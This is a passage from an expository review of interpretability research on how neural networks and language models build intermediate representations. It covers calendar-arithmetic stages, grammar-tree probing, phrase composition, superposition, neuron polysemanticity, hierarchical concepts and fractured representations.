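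Trained classifiers can use such information in practice. In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) averaged the word vectors of Wikipedia sentences and trained a classifier to tell from each average whether the sentence contained a given word. Averages with 100 or 300 dimensions gave much better results than vectors from a recurrent network that read the words in order.

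A flat network could use token counts to recognise the composites. Three visible roots contain 27 tokens, and the counts of the ten token types will usually differ from one composite to another. Suppose that an attention head gives all these tokens equal weight and adds up their vectors. For each root, nine copies of the average have the same sum as the nine original vectors:

9 × (*v*<sub>1</sub> + *v*<sub>2</sub> + … + *v*<sub>9</sub>) / 9 = *v*<sub>1</sub> + *v*<sub>2</sub> + … + *v*<sub>9</sub>

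The replacement would then change nothing, so the composite would survive even if the network had no root codes. In the real network the match would be only approximate, because the network normalises the vectors before attention and the averages come from many boards. The test therefore rules out a flat network that detects particular tokens in particular cells, but not one that counts tokens.

One could exclude the second kind by making all ten roots from the same nine tokens in different arrangements. Every root would then have the same token counts, so the averages could identify a root only if the network had already computed it from the arrangement.

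### Does a single-direction edit change only its target?

The necessity test is better evidence against token counting, because the researchers changed the roots and checked that the tokens were still readable. But they checked the tokens one at a time, so they could have missed small changes that add up across tokens.

Take a two-number code in which the first number is +1 for root A and −1 for root B, and the second is +1 or −1 for two kinds of token. Suppose that 60% of A's tokens and 40% of B's are of the +1 kind. The average activations are then (1, 0.2) for A and (−1, −0.2) for B. If the edit replaces the component of A's activations along the line between these averages with that of B's average, the two kinds of token change as follows:

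(1, 1) → (−1.15, 0.57)

(1, −1) → (−0.77, −1.35)

The first number now indicates B, and the second still has the correct sign, so a probe would identify every token correctly. But the average of the second number over A's tokens has moved from 0.2 to −0.2, which is the average for B. A flat network that added up the tokens would also lose the composite.

This happens because the direction between the averages includes a small token component. A maximum-margin classifier would avoid that component here, because both roots contain both kinds of token, so the widest gap between them lies along the first number alone. Ferry and colleagues took their directions from the weights of trained classifiers, which may include some of the token component, depending on how the classifiers were trained. Two random roots share nearly four of the ten token types on average. This overlap helps a classifier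 separate the root from its tokens but doesn't guarantee that it will.

Side effects of this kind are common in language models. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) edited BERT's representation of whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural. They used separately trained probes to score, from 0 to 1, how fully the edit changed that property and how well it preserved the model's representation of another noun's number. In the last layer, the most reliable method scored 1.00 for changing the subject's number but 0.72 for preserving the other noun's. Like the method used on the boards, it moves activations along directions from a series of classifiers.

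They found that methods that replaced a property with another value, as Ferry and colleagues did on the boards, worked better than methods that tried to erase it. But no method was reliable at every layer, and linear edits were less reliable than nonlinear ones in BERT's early and middle layers. Preserving token identity on the boards is therefore useful evidence that an edit changed nothing else, but it doesn't prove it.

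Another common source of error is choosing which part of an activation to replace by training that part to have a large effect. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) found that replacing a part chosen this way often changes a language model's output more than replacing the whole activation, and that changing the training objective removed most of this excess. This error does not apply to the boards, because the classifiers were trained only to tell activations apart, not to find directions with a large effect on the composite.

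### Getting the missing root from the composite

The evidence that the network unpacks the composite into the missing root is weaker. Ferry and colleagues edited the hidden tokens at the second attention layer's update, changing either the composite or the missing root along a single direction. They then used probes to measure how well later stages represented the missing root.

Both edits greatly reduced the probes' accuracy, while edits along random directions had little or no effect. Changing the composite reduced accuracy more than changing the root directly in two of the four runs, and about as much in the other two. The researchers interpret this as evidence that the network derives the root from the composite.

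However, the researchers found it easier to change the root without disturbing the composite than the reverse. An edit that damages both codes can do more harm than one that damages only the root, even if later layers never use the composite, so the larger effect in two runs may come from the imprecision of the composite edit. A fairer comparison would adjust the edits to do the same immediate damage to the root, then check whether also changing the composite made the later damage worse.

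The strong effect of editing the root directly also needs an explanation. If later layers computed the missing root entirely from the composite, they might restore it after an edit that left the composite intact. Perhaps the second attention layer writes some information about the missing root without going through the composite, or perhaps the later layers add the correct root without removing the incorrect one, which would interfere with the probes' readings.

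The dataset makes these possibilities hard to tell apart, because the composite and the position of the gap determine the missing root. The network could learn to infer the composite from the three visible roots and then the fourth root from the composite, or it could learn to predict the fourth root directly from the three visible ones. Both methods give the same answer on every complete composite in the training data.

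Ferry and colleagues did not test whether the composite is enough to produce the missing root. They could not use averages, as they had for the visible tokens, because each hidden token also needs information about its own place, which averaging would remove. The closest substitute is the earlier swap that made the network fill a gap with e instead of a. If the averages in that experiment covered boards with different roots missing, the result shows that the network can combine a new composite with the gap's existing place to produce the right root.

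## Do language models compute wholes in stages from intermediate results?

On the masked boards, three visible roots of a composite determined the fourth, so a network could have predicted the missing root without using the composite. Calendar arithmetic makes the stages easier to tell apart, because researchers can change the intermediate result and calculate what the answer should become. Arora and colleagues gave language models prompts in which a conference runs from January 13 to March 13, and the model has to continue a sentence about the same length of time starting on May 13. The next word should be "July". If A, B and C stand for the three months, and one counts around the twelve-month cycle, the answer is

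D = C + (B − A)

The prompt doesn't include the gap, B − A, which is two months here. A model that works in stages would first compute the gap and then add it to May. A flat computation would get July directly from the three months in the prompt, without representing the gap.

### Finding the gap inside an activation

The researchers ran all 12 × 12 × 12 = 1,728 combinations of months, each in ten versions with different names, dates and words for the event. They recorded the activation at the last token after every layer and used functional ANOVA to split it into main effects and interactions.

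This split suits the task well because it puts the gap and the answer in different terms. For any fixed A, the gap takes each of its twelve values once as B runs through the year. A code for the gap therefore has the same average whatever A is, so it contributes nothing to A's main effect. The same holds for B, so the code can appear only in the interaction between A and B. With any two of the three months fixed, the answer takes every value once as the third runs through the year, so a code for the answer can appear only in the three-way interaction.

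The interaction between A and B might also contain other things, such as an unrelated code for each pair of months. To measure how much of it reflects the gap, the researchers averaged the interaction vectors of all pairs with the same gap (January and March, February and April, and so on). They then divided the mean squared length of these averages by that of the original vectors. The result is 1 if the interaction depends only on the gap, and about 0.09 if the vectors are random. For the answer and the three-way interaction, random vectors give 0.008.

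The main results concern Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. It ranked the correct month first on 62.2% of prompts and in its top three on 85.4%. The researchers mostly used top-three accuracy because it depends less on the size of the gap. In the middle layers, the interaction between A and B depended strongly on the gap, and its share of the activations' variance peaked at layer 15. The three-way interaction had little structure until about layer 17. At layer 18 it began to depend on the answer, and its share of the variance rose sharply.

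### Removing the gap and changing it

Arora and colleagues tested whether the model uses these terms by editing the last token's activation at one layer and then running the remaining layers. They removed either one interaction or everything except the mean and one interaction.

| Edit | Around layers 15–17 | From about layer 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the gap term | Largest drop in accuracy | Smaller effect |
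| Keep only the mean and the gap term | Accuracy preserved | Accuracy falls sharply |
| Remove the answer term | No sharp drop | Accuracy falls sharply |
| Keep only the mean and the answer term | About as bad as keeping the mean alone | Better than the unedited model |

The model can answer even when its last token holds the gap but no longer holds C. The edit leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged, so later attention heads can still fetch "May" from its own token. This would fit a model that adds the third month only after it has found the gap.

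In the test closest to the board experiments, the researchers removed the gap term at layer 15 and repeated the ANOVA at every later layer. The answer term no longer emerged at layer 18. It became slightly better organised near the end of the network, but its share of the variance remained far below normal. The separate codes for A, B and C and the months' own tokens were still in place, so a flat computation should have had all the inputs it needed. This is good evidence that the answer term depends on the gap term, though the researchers report the test only for months in Llama-3.1-8B.

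Removing a term can also do harm simply by putting the network in an unusual state. The calendar study also includes a replacement test of the kind that the board experiments lacked:

edited activation = activation + *h*(new gap) − *h*(old gap)

Here *h* is the average interaction vector for a given gap. Changing the gap from two months to six should change the answer from July to November. The edit worked best at layers 15 to 17, where it raised the score of the shifted answer. From layer 18 onward it had less effect, and the same kind of edit to the answer term began to work. Because each *h* is an average over every pair of months with that gap, it can't encode a particular A or B. The model must therefore be using the gap itself, at least on many of the prompts.

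### Neat patterns that the model doesn't use

The same sum can be done in another order, by finding the step from January to May and adding it to March, which also gives July. Llama's activations contain what this route would require, since the interaction between A and C depends strongly on the difference between those two months. The interaction between B and C has a similar structure. But removing either interaction barely affected accuracy, and keeping either one with the mean did not preserve accuracy the way keeping the gap did.

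These unused patterns may arise just because the months appear together. Arora and colleagues tried a prompt that mentions three months but asks only which month follows the third, and another that lists three talks and asks for the date of the second. In both, the pairwise interactions still depended on the differences between months but accounted for little of the variance. The answer term was negligible in both prompts, and also when they replaced the months in the original prompt with fruits, which have no order.

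So a plot of the activations could show a circle of month differences even if the model never subtracts one month from another. The pairwise terms were also much larger when two of the months were the same. For example, the interaction vectors for a gap of zero were about three times as long as those for a gap of six. The researchers left prompts with repeated months out of their main analysis because they would have dominated the measurements.

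The stages came in the same order in all seven models tested, which were from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families and had 3 to 24 billion parameters. Removing the gap always did its damage at an earlier layer than removing the answer, though in the Gemma models the shift from gap to answer was spread over several layers. The order also held for weekdays and musical notes, and for hours in the two Llama models. Hours were not tested in the other models because they split some hours into more tokens than others, which would have misaligned the prompts.

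The gap code also seems to be partly independent of what the model is counting. When the researchers took the gap term from prompts about hours and put it into prompts about months, this restored much of the accuracy lost when they removed the original term. Vectors that combined the two kinds of prompt could also shift the answer by a chosen number of months. In the Llama models, however, transfer worked better from hours to months than from months to hours.

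The answer term transferred much less reliably. It did much better when the researchers first rotated the subspace from one kind of prompt to match that from the other, so the two codes may have a similar shape but lie in different directions. One possible reason is that a gap of two can apply to any cycle, whereas the model must soon turn the answer into a particular word.

The table shows that the model, surprisingly, did better with only the mean and the answer term than with its full activation. Arora and colleagues suggest that the other terms interfere in the last few layers. Removing those terms isn't a practical way to improve a model, since extracting the answer term requires activations from all 1,728 prompts. But the result suggests that the final layers can work from the finished answer without a separate record of how the model reached it.

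### Which level of a tree appears at which layer?

The calendar task has only two stages. Composing a sentence can take many, because words form phrases and phrases form larger phrases. A context-free grammar produces this nested structure with rules that replace one symbol with several. For example, a rule might replace "sentence" with "noun phrase" followed by "verb phrase". If researchers write the grammar themselves, they know the tree behind every sequence and can check where a network represents each level.

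*How transformers learn structured data* used simple trees. The root was one of four symbols. It produced two symbols, each of those produced two more, and so on for four levels, which gave 16 tokens. Each pair of symbols had only one possible parent, so the tokens determined the whole tree. The transformer had four layers with one attention head each and learned to fill in a single masked token.

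Probes on the first layer could accurately recover only the symbol directly above each pair of tokens. With each further layer, the probes reached one level higher in the tree, up to the root on the fourth. Attention also widened, from neighbouring tokens in the early layers to larger blocks in the later ones.

The probes did better on some layers than on others, although they all had the same number of training examples. This suggests that the probes, which were small neural networks, had not worked out the tree by themselves. The researchers also changed the transformer's training data. In one version, tokens within a block of four still came from a shared ancestor, but the four blocks were independent once the root was known. A network trained on these sequences encoded ancestors only up to the block of four, even when tested on sequences from the full tree. A network trained on blocks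 of two stopped one level lower. The networks therefore represented the higher levels only when those levels had helped them fill gaps during training. Similarly, the board networks formed composites only if training had hidden whole roots.

The network also learned the lower levels of the tree before the higher ones. The researchers compared its predictions with those of exact algorithms that took account of only some of the levels. Early in training, the predictions were closest to those of an algorithm that ignored most of the hierarchy, and they later came to match those of algorithms that included more of it.

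Four layers are enough to fill a gap exactly, although the usual algorithm takes eight steps in a tree with four levels because it sends information from the tokens up to the root and then back down. The researchers showed by construction that a four-layer transformer can do both passes at once if each token carries some additional intermediate quantities. For these trees it would need 28 numbers per token, and the trained network had 128. The constructed network keeps position and symbol information in separate parts of the vector, but the researchers don't claim that the trained one does.

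A three-layer network learned to name the root about as well as a four-layer one, so one level per layer is not the only arrangement that works.

### Longer and more ambiguous sequences

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models with the architecture of GPT-2 small to predict the next token in strings generated by harder grammars. The grammars' trees had seven levels, the strings often ran to hundreds of tokens, and most grammars had only three symbols at each level. A short stretch of tokens could therefore come from several different symbols, and the right one could be identified only from the surrounding text.

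The textbook way to parse such a string is dynamic programming, which records which symbols could have produced each short stretch, then combines the records of neighbouring stretches until it covers the whole string. It would be hard to test directly whether transformers do something similar, because there are countless ways to carry out the procedure. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore looked for what every version requires, which is a record of each phrase's symbol and a way to combine neighbouring phrases.

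Linear probes recovered the records. Symbols near the tokens could be decoded from early layers, but symbols near the root only from deeper ones. The information was stored close to the last token of each phrase, the earliest point at which a model processing text from left to right can detect that the phrase is complete. The table gives the accuracy of probes on the last layer for the hardest grammar, where level 6 is just above the tokens and level 2 is just below the root.

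| Network | Level 6 | Level 5 | Level 4 | Level 3 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 with relative positions | 100% | 97.5% | 94.8% | 92.9% | 93.5% |
| GPT-2 with fixed attention | 100% | 98.2% | 95.8% | 93.2% | 93.5% |
| DeBERTa, trained on masked tokens | 100% | 99.6% | 96.3% | 84.0% | 77.5% |
| Untrained network | 71.3% | 49.9% | 44.6% | 59.1% | 68.6% |

Attention from the end of one phrase tended to favour the end of the adjacent phrase, even after Allen-Zhu and Li subtracted the average effect of distance. Dynamic programming needs this connection to combine phrases. They consider it strong evidence that the models largely mimic the procedure.

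The network in the second row of the table gives some reason for doubt. Each of its attention heads always averaged over a fixed number of preceding tokens, so it could not attend selectively to the ends of phrases. The tree was just as readable from the network's activations. The network also predicted the next token better than the original GPT-2, though not as well as the version with relative positions. Attention to phrase ends may make a model more accurate, but it can't be necessary for representing the tree.

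DeBERTa had the most trouble near the root. Allen-Zhu and Li explain this by noting that a model can often fill a gap using only the 20 or so tokens around it. That need not conflict with the success of masked training on the smaller trees, where the entire sequence was 16 tokens long.

More recently, *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026) described how to construct transformers that carry out this bottom-up parsing for grammars of fixed depth, so the architecture is capable of it. Evidence on whether trained transformers do this still consists of probes and attention patterns. The calendar study changed the gap inside the network to test its effect, but none of these studies changed a lower phrase's symbol to see whether the higher phrase's symbol changed with it.

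### Is a phrase's vector built from its words?

Ordinary text has no agreed list of intermediate symbols, so earlier researchers asked the looser question of how a phrase's vector relates to its words. Two studies of small language models reached conclusions that seem to conflict.

*Assessing Phrasal Representation and Composition in Transformers* (Yu and Ettinger, 2020) first compared the similarity of phrase vectors with human ratings of how closely the phrases were related. It tested five models, including BERT and RoBERTa, on 3,345 pairs of two-word phrases. The similarities matched the ratings quite well, especially when the vectors were averaged over all the words in a phrase. But this agreement could come from shared words, since any method that registers individual words will find "average person" and "person average" similar.

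The researchers therefore repeated the test on 410 pairs that contained the same two words in opposite orders. People rated "adult female" and "female adult" as closely related (0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1) and "law school" and "school law" much less so (0.38). The correlation with human ratings fell sharply on these pairs, often to about zero, but recovered somewhat when the phrases appeared inside sentences. Yu and Ettinger concluded that the vectors represented the words faithfully but showed little sign of more sophisticated composition.

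The second study was more positive about structure. Liu and Neubig (2022), in *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?*, took 823,000 phrases from a collection of parsed sentences and tried to predict each phrase's vector from those of its two parts. The best simple rule was usually a weighted sum plus a constant:

phrase ≈ *α*<sub>1</sub> × left part + *α*<sub>2</sub> × right part + *β*

For one type of BERT vector, the weights were 12 for the left part and 20 for the right. The predictions pointed in nearly the right direction, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because the vectors in these models all tend to point in similar directions. The researchers also measured how close each prediction was to the vector of a random phrase, and the weighted sum with a constant still did best in most cases.

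If predictability reflected composition in the human sense, idioms should be hard to predict. But ratings collected for about 1,000 phrases were only weakly related to predictability, with a highest correlation of 0.19, for RoBERTa, and correlations near zero for several models. When idioms were compared with ordinary phrases of the same grammatical form, the idiom was less predictable only 60% of the time, even in the best model. RoBERTa's representation of "noble gas" was also closer to "noble" than to "gas".

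The two results are compatible. A representation that merely averages word vectors would do well in Liu and Neubig's test, because the average for "green eggs and ham" lies halfway between the averages for "green eggs" and "and ham". It would fail Yu and Ettinger's test, because "law school" and "school law" have the same average. A phrase's vector can therefore be highly predictable from the vectors of its parts because it contains little information beyond which words are in the phrase.

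Neither test shows whether a model builds the phrase in stages. Liu and Neubig obtained the vectors for a phrase and its parts by running the model on each separately. When the model reads the full phrase, it may form no vector for "green eggs", or it may form one but not use it. Murty and colleagues (2022), as summarised by Allen-Zhu and Li, devised a score for how tree-like a transformer's computation is and found that it rises during training. This finding describes a trend, so it is compatible with both of the other results.

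All these models are small and old by current standards, and larger, newer models may not share their failures. For example, McCoy and colleagues' edits to GPT-OSS could move "clever" from one noun to another and change the model's answer accordingly. This would not have worked if the model's vectors recorded only which words were present. But the edits concern which word fills which role, so they don't show whether the model composes a phrase before it composes the sentence.

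### When do different inputs come to share a representation?

January to March and February to April both give a gap of two. Stages are useful only if the model treats such inputs alike, so that whatever it has learned to do with one gap of two applies to all of them. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, studied how this sharing arises. They trained small transformers from scratch on a task with two steps:

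*b* = *f*<sub>1</sub>(*x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>)

answer = *f*<sub>2</sub>(*b*, *x*<sub>3</sub>)

There were 50 tokens, and both functions were random tables. The training data included the three inputs and the final answer but not *b*. Since the tables had no regularities, the network could learn that two pairs were equivalent only from examples in which they behaved the same way.

Suppose that the pairs (3, 8) and (5, 1) both lead to *b* = 7. If the training data contain both pairs with *x*<sub>3</sub> = 4, the answers will match, which is one piece of evidence that the pairs are interchangeable. A learner that treats them as interchangeable can infer the answer to (5, 1, 9) from the known answer to (3, 8, 9). Chang and colleagues call the inputs reachable through such substitutions the data's coverage, and they count how many shared contexts support the substitutions.

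With 5,000 training examples, one shared context was enough in principle to cover every test input made from familiar steps, but the network needed more in practice. Even with 10,000 examples and very long training, it became accurate much sooner on test inputs with many supporting contexts than on those with few. Accuracy on inputs outside the coverage stayed at chance (2%).

Clusters in the activations explained this result. At the second input token, after a few layers, inputs with the same *b* clustered together, more tightly where there was more evidence. Inputs outside the coverage did not cluster. The researchers confirmed by intervention that the clusters affected the answer. They also found that a cluster for *b* = 7 need not resemble the network's embedding of token 7. The logit lens, a common method of reading intermediate results, decodes an activation partway through the network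 into a word as if it were the final activation. It can therefore miss an intermediate result that the network represents and uses.

Gathering enough shared contexts takes a lot of data. For a vocabulary of *n* tokens, Chang and colleagues proved that a learner who requires *k* shared contexts needs a number of examples that grows roughly as

*n*<sup>2.5 − 0.5/*k*</sup>

The amount of data needed grows as a power of the vocabulary size. The predicted exponent is 2 if one context is enough, 2.25 if the learner needs two, and close to 2.5 if it needs many. The measured exponent on the two-step task was 2.26, so doubling the vocabulary requires almost five times as much data. A three-step task had an exponent of 2.58. Increasing the network from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters barely changed these exponents. The exponent for Mamba, a network that does not use attention, also fell within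 the predicted range on the two-step task.

### An input that matters twice

The outcome was quite different when the second step also depended directly on *x*<sub>2</sub>:

answer = *f*<sub>2</sub>(*b*, *x*<sub>2</sub>, *x*<sub>3</sub>)

The pairs (3, 8) and (5, 1) still give *b* = 7, but they are no longer interchangeable, because the second step also uses *x*<sub>2</sub>, which is 8 in one case and 1 in the other. Pairs that give the same *b* are now interchangeable only if they also share *x*<sub>2</sub>, so the network formed a separate cluster for each combination of *b* and *x*<sub>2</sub>. Activations that shared only *b* were no more alike than any others.

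This is a joint representation of the two values. The network could instead have kept *b* and *x*<sub>2</sub> in separate subspaces, which would have been enough for the second step. Activations with the same *b* would then have shared a component, which the similarity measure would probably have detected. Training on this data did not favour that arrangement, because no two examples showed the same *b* having the same effect across different values of *x*<sub>2</sub>.

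The joint code took a lot of data and training to learn. On the simpler task, the network went from failure to near-perfect accuracy at around 20,000 examples. On the harder one, it still failed with 50,000 examples out of about 61,000 possible combinations of familiar steps, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters did not do significantly better. After 36,000 passes through the data, accuracy reached 96%, but the network still had no common code for *b*. A network can thus answer almost every question correctly without having the intermediate result that a person would use to explain the task.

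Writing out the steps only partly helped. When Chang and colleagues trained the networks to produce *b* as a token before the answer, the exponent for the three-step task fell from 2.58 to 1.76, and the exponents for tasks with two, three and five steps became nearly identical. But when *x*<sub>2</sub> was used twice, the networks still made errors after training that was sufficient for the simpler task. The activations at the written *b* also still varied with *x*<sub>2</sub>, even though the token was the same.

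The calendar prompts are the favourable case because A and B affect the correct answer only through the gap. Months also have an order that random tables lack, so a language model does not need separate evidence for every pair. Chang and colleagues expect such regularities, and the reuse of one operation at several steps, to let models generalise beyond the limits they measured. They suggest that planning may be harder for language models partly because a plan's current state often affects the outcome through more than one path, though they tested this only on their artificial tasks.

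## When do features share directions instead of being kept apart?

Chang and colleagues' networks merged two values because nothing in the training data favoured separating them. Features can also share directions because the network has too few dimensions, because one feature implies another, because training found a disorganised solution that still produces the right output, or because a feature's direction changes with context. Sometimes the tools researchers use to find features merge ones that the network keeps apart.

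### More features than dimensions

A residual stream with 5,000 dimensions has room for only 5,000 perpendicular directions, and a language model probably needs many more features than that. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues showed how small networks store more features than they have dimensions by using overlapping directions. This arrangement, called superposition, works if the features are sparse, meaning that only a few are active at a time.

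For example, three features fit in a plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

*a* = (1, 0), *b* = (−0.5, 0.87), *c* = (−0.5, −0.87)

When only *a* is active, the dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A unit that outputs zero for negative inputs removes the two false readings, so the network recovers *a* exactly. The overlap causes errors only when features are active together. When *a* and *b* are both active, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the network detects the right two features but at half their strength.

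In a space with thousands of dimensions, many more directions can be almost perpendicular, so each pair interferes much less. In an example from Mackey and colleagues, a model might represent "Paris" as a sum of the directions for France, capital cities and art, but not baseball.

Superposition breaks only one of the requirements for factorisation, that the subspaces be independent. The three features above take up one dimension each but only two together. Each feature still has the same code in every context, and the codes still add without an interaction term. Superposition is unlikely for the two features tested on the masked boards, because every object token has both an object and a position, so overlap between the two would cause constant interference.

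### Are individual neurons mixed?

Much of the early evidence for superposition came from neurons, the hidden units of an MLP. This hidden layer has preferred axes, unlike the residual stream, because the network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. Many neurons seemed polysemantic, meaning they responded to unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

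Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains. If two neurons represent one feature along (1, 1) and another along (1, −1), both neurons respond to both features, even though the features are perpendicular.

In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* went further and argued that researchers had misread the classic examples. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model, had been easy to interpret. With later improvements to the architecture, but the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of them were. Cammarata also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. The neurons in smaller networks covered broader categories, such as cars of every kind, instead of mixing unrelated ones. This is evidence against superposition in these neurons, because superposition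 should cause more mixing in smaller networks.

Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's range) have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. These figures depend on how one counts jobs and whether one includes weak activations. For example, one neuron detected "iy" at first, then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". One could reasonably count this as a single job that grew or as two jobs.

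Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what activates neurons and what they add to the residual stream. Each neuron adds one fixed vector, scaled by its activation. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" in text about both John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and the author of the fourth Gospel. Its output has the same meaning in both cases, although the neuron looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs.

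Some older networks may be different. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that principal components explained AlexNet, an image model from 2012, better than neurons did. This is compatible with Cammarata's view that early architectures were unusually messy.

Even if most neurons have one job, the residual stream can still be short of room. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of many small MLPs. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the activations in these MLPs increased the model's loss by only 2.9%. A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed to stay within the same increase in loss. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about 286,000 neurons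 per token, compared with 14,000 for the smallest, although this was a smaller share of its neurons (21.5% compared with 37.9%).

These counts don't show how many jobs each neuron has, so they can't confirm or refute the 90% estimate. But the largest Gemma 3 model has only 5,376 dimensions in its residual stream, so the vectors that 286,000 neurons add to it can't all be linearly independent. Many may be variations on the same concept, and they come from different layers, so later ones can reuse space no longer needed for earlier ones. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, therefore expects this kind of compression in the residual stream but not in the neurons, arguing in part that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference.

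### Kenya and Africa

Superposition suits features that rarely occur together, but a concept in a hierarchy always occurs with the broader concept above it. For example, anything in Kenya is also in Africa. Researchers can't vary the continent while keeping the country fixed, so the usual tests of independence don't apply to this pair.

A simple code for places might use one number for the continent, one for the country within Africa, and one for the country within Asia:

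Africa = (2, 0, 0), Kenya = (2, 1, 0), Egypt = (2, −1, 0)

Asia = (−2, 0, 0), Japan = (−2, 0, 1), China = (−2, 0, −1)

The vectors for Kenya and Africa are only 27 degrees apart, so this code doesn't separate the two. But it does separate the continent from the choice of country within it, because the difference between Kenya and Egypt, (0, 2, 0), is perpendicular to Africa.

Park and colleagues derived this kind of arrangement in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2025) and found it in the word vectors that models use at the output. Their main result, as Sakata, Ito and colleagues summarise it in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), is that the direction for a broad concept is orthogonal to the directions that distinguish its subcategories. Golechha and colleagues' objection that whitening alone can produce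 such orthogonality applies here too.

Sakata and colleagues looked for hierarchies of locations, people, organisations, organisms and research topics in the intermediate layers of four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. For each kind of hierarchy, they fitted a linear map from the model's vector for an item, such as Tokyo, to its later vector for the category above, such as Japan. Inverting the map gave them a direction for "part of Japan" among the vectors for cities. They tested the method on branches left out of the fitting. For locations, they fitted it on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested it on Asia and Africa.

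In Llama-3.1-8B, these directions identified the right category 75% of the time on average, compared with 55% for an ordinary linear classifier. Editing the model by subtracting the old category's direction and adding the new one's made the new category more probable than the old one in 56% of cases. Random edits of the same size almost never did. Directions that identified categories accurately did not always work for changing them. In Qwen3-14B, the directions for organisms were 80% accurate, but only 12% of the edits worked.

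Reading and editing categories both worked best in a subspace of about 150 to 250 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions. Directions fitted on one kind of hierarchy could often read categories in another, but were much less successful at editing them. The model therefore seems to represent people and places, for example, in partly different subspaces, although the categories formed similarly shaped patterns within them.

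In a further test, the researchers changed only the country and then asked the model about the region and continent as well. After they changed the country of Tiberias from Israel to Morocco, the model also favoured Northern Africa over Western Asia, and Africa over Asia. These are the success rates for Llama-3.1-8B on locations:

| New country | Country changes | Region | Continent |
|---|---|---|---|
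| In the same region | 42% | Stays the same: 85% | Stays the same: 85% |
| In another region of the same continent | 32% | Changes: 55% | Stays the same: 85% |
| On another continent | 30% | Changes: 56% | Changes: 63% |

When the new country was on another continent, the continent changed twice as often as the country did. Overlapping directions explain this better than the idea that the model works out the continent from the country. In the simple code, changing Japan to Kenya means adding (4, 1, −1), which is mostly a change of continent, while changing Egypt to Kenya means adding (0, 2, 0), which does not change the continent. Sakata and colleagues do not claim that the effect passes from one level to the next.

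### The same skull from two networks

A network can also be disorganised even if it has enough room and its task has a simple structure. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, call a representation fractured if the network handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms, and entangled if mechanisms that should be independent affect one another. They hypothesise that training a network towards a fixed objective tends to produce both problems, even when the output is perfect.

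Researchers tested this on small networks that each draw one image. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre and outputs the pixel's colour, so running it on every pixel produces the image. Plotting a hidden neuron's activation at every pixel also produces an image, which shows what that neuron contributes.

One of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people chose the images they liked and an evolutionary algorithm altered the networks that produced them. Repeated rounds of this led to an image of a skull. Kumar and colleagues then used gradient descent to train a second network, with the same architecture but new random weights, to draw the same skull, and the two images looked identical.

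The evolved network was symmetrical from its early layers onward and had different neurons for the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network contained a patchwork of irregular patterns, and the two halves of the skull did not match until the output layer. Changing a single weight in the evolved network could alter the height of the mouth or make the skull wink, while such changes in the trained network only distorted the image.

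The trained network might look disordered only because its features do not line up with individual neurons. To test this, the researchers plotted its principal components and changed its weights in random directions, but it still looked disordered. The evolved network, by contrast, still changed in meaningful ways when they altered its weights at random.

Kumar and colleagues think the order of learning matters. The Picbreeder skull's ancestors were symmetrical long before they looked like skulls, so its later features could build on that symmetry. The researchers do not attribute the problem to gradient descent alone. In an earlier study, networks that the same evolutionary algorithm had evolved towards a fixed target image were also larger and more complicated than the Picbreeder originals.

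### Does the skull contradict the hidden-factor results?

Shai and colleagues also used gradient descent and a fixed objective, yet their transformers kept five hidden factors largely separate. Such training therefore does not always produce disorder, and Kumar and colleagues do not claim that it does.

The training data probably explain much of the difference. The skull network saw only one skull, whose mouth never changed size and whose eyes never closed, so nothing in the data made these properties separate factors. Learning each patch of the image independently gave the same score as learning a general rule. In the hidden-factor experiments, all five factors varied independently, so the transformers had to predict many combinations of them. For future work, Kumar and colleagues suggest training a network on two skulls, then four, and eventually trillions, to see whether it discovers the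 symmetry.

Varied data may not be enough to keep features apart if some combinations are missing. The dot-drawing network saw every value of each coordinate in training but still mixed the two.

The two studies also measured different things. Shai and colleagues measured where activations store each factor, while Kumar and colleagues mainly examined how a network computes its output. A network could compute a factor with different mechanisms in different contexts but write the result to the same subspace each time. Its representation would then be factorised even though its computation was fractured.

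OthelloGPT, the board-game model, may be a real example of features sharing directions. Lee and colleagues found shared structure in how it represents the squares, but Kumar and colleagues cite other work that found a model of this kind updates the board with many narrow rules. One rule changes the state of B4, C4 and D4 only if a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied.

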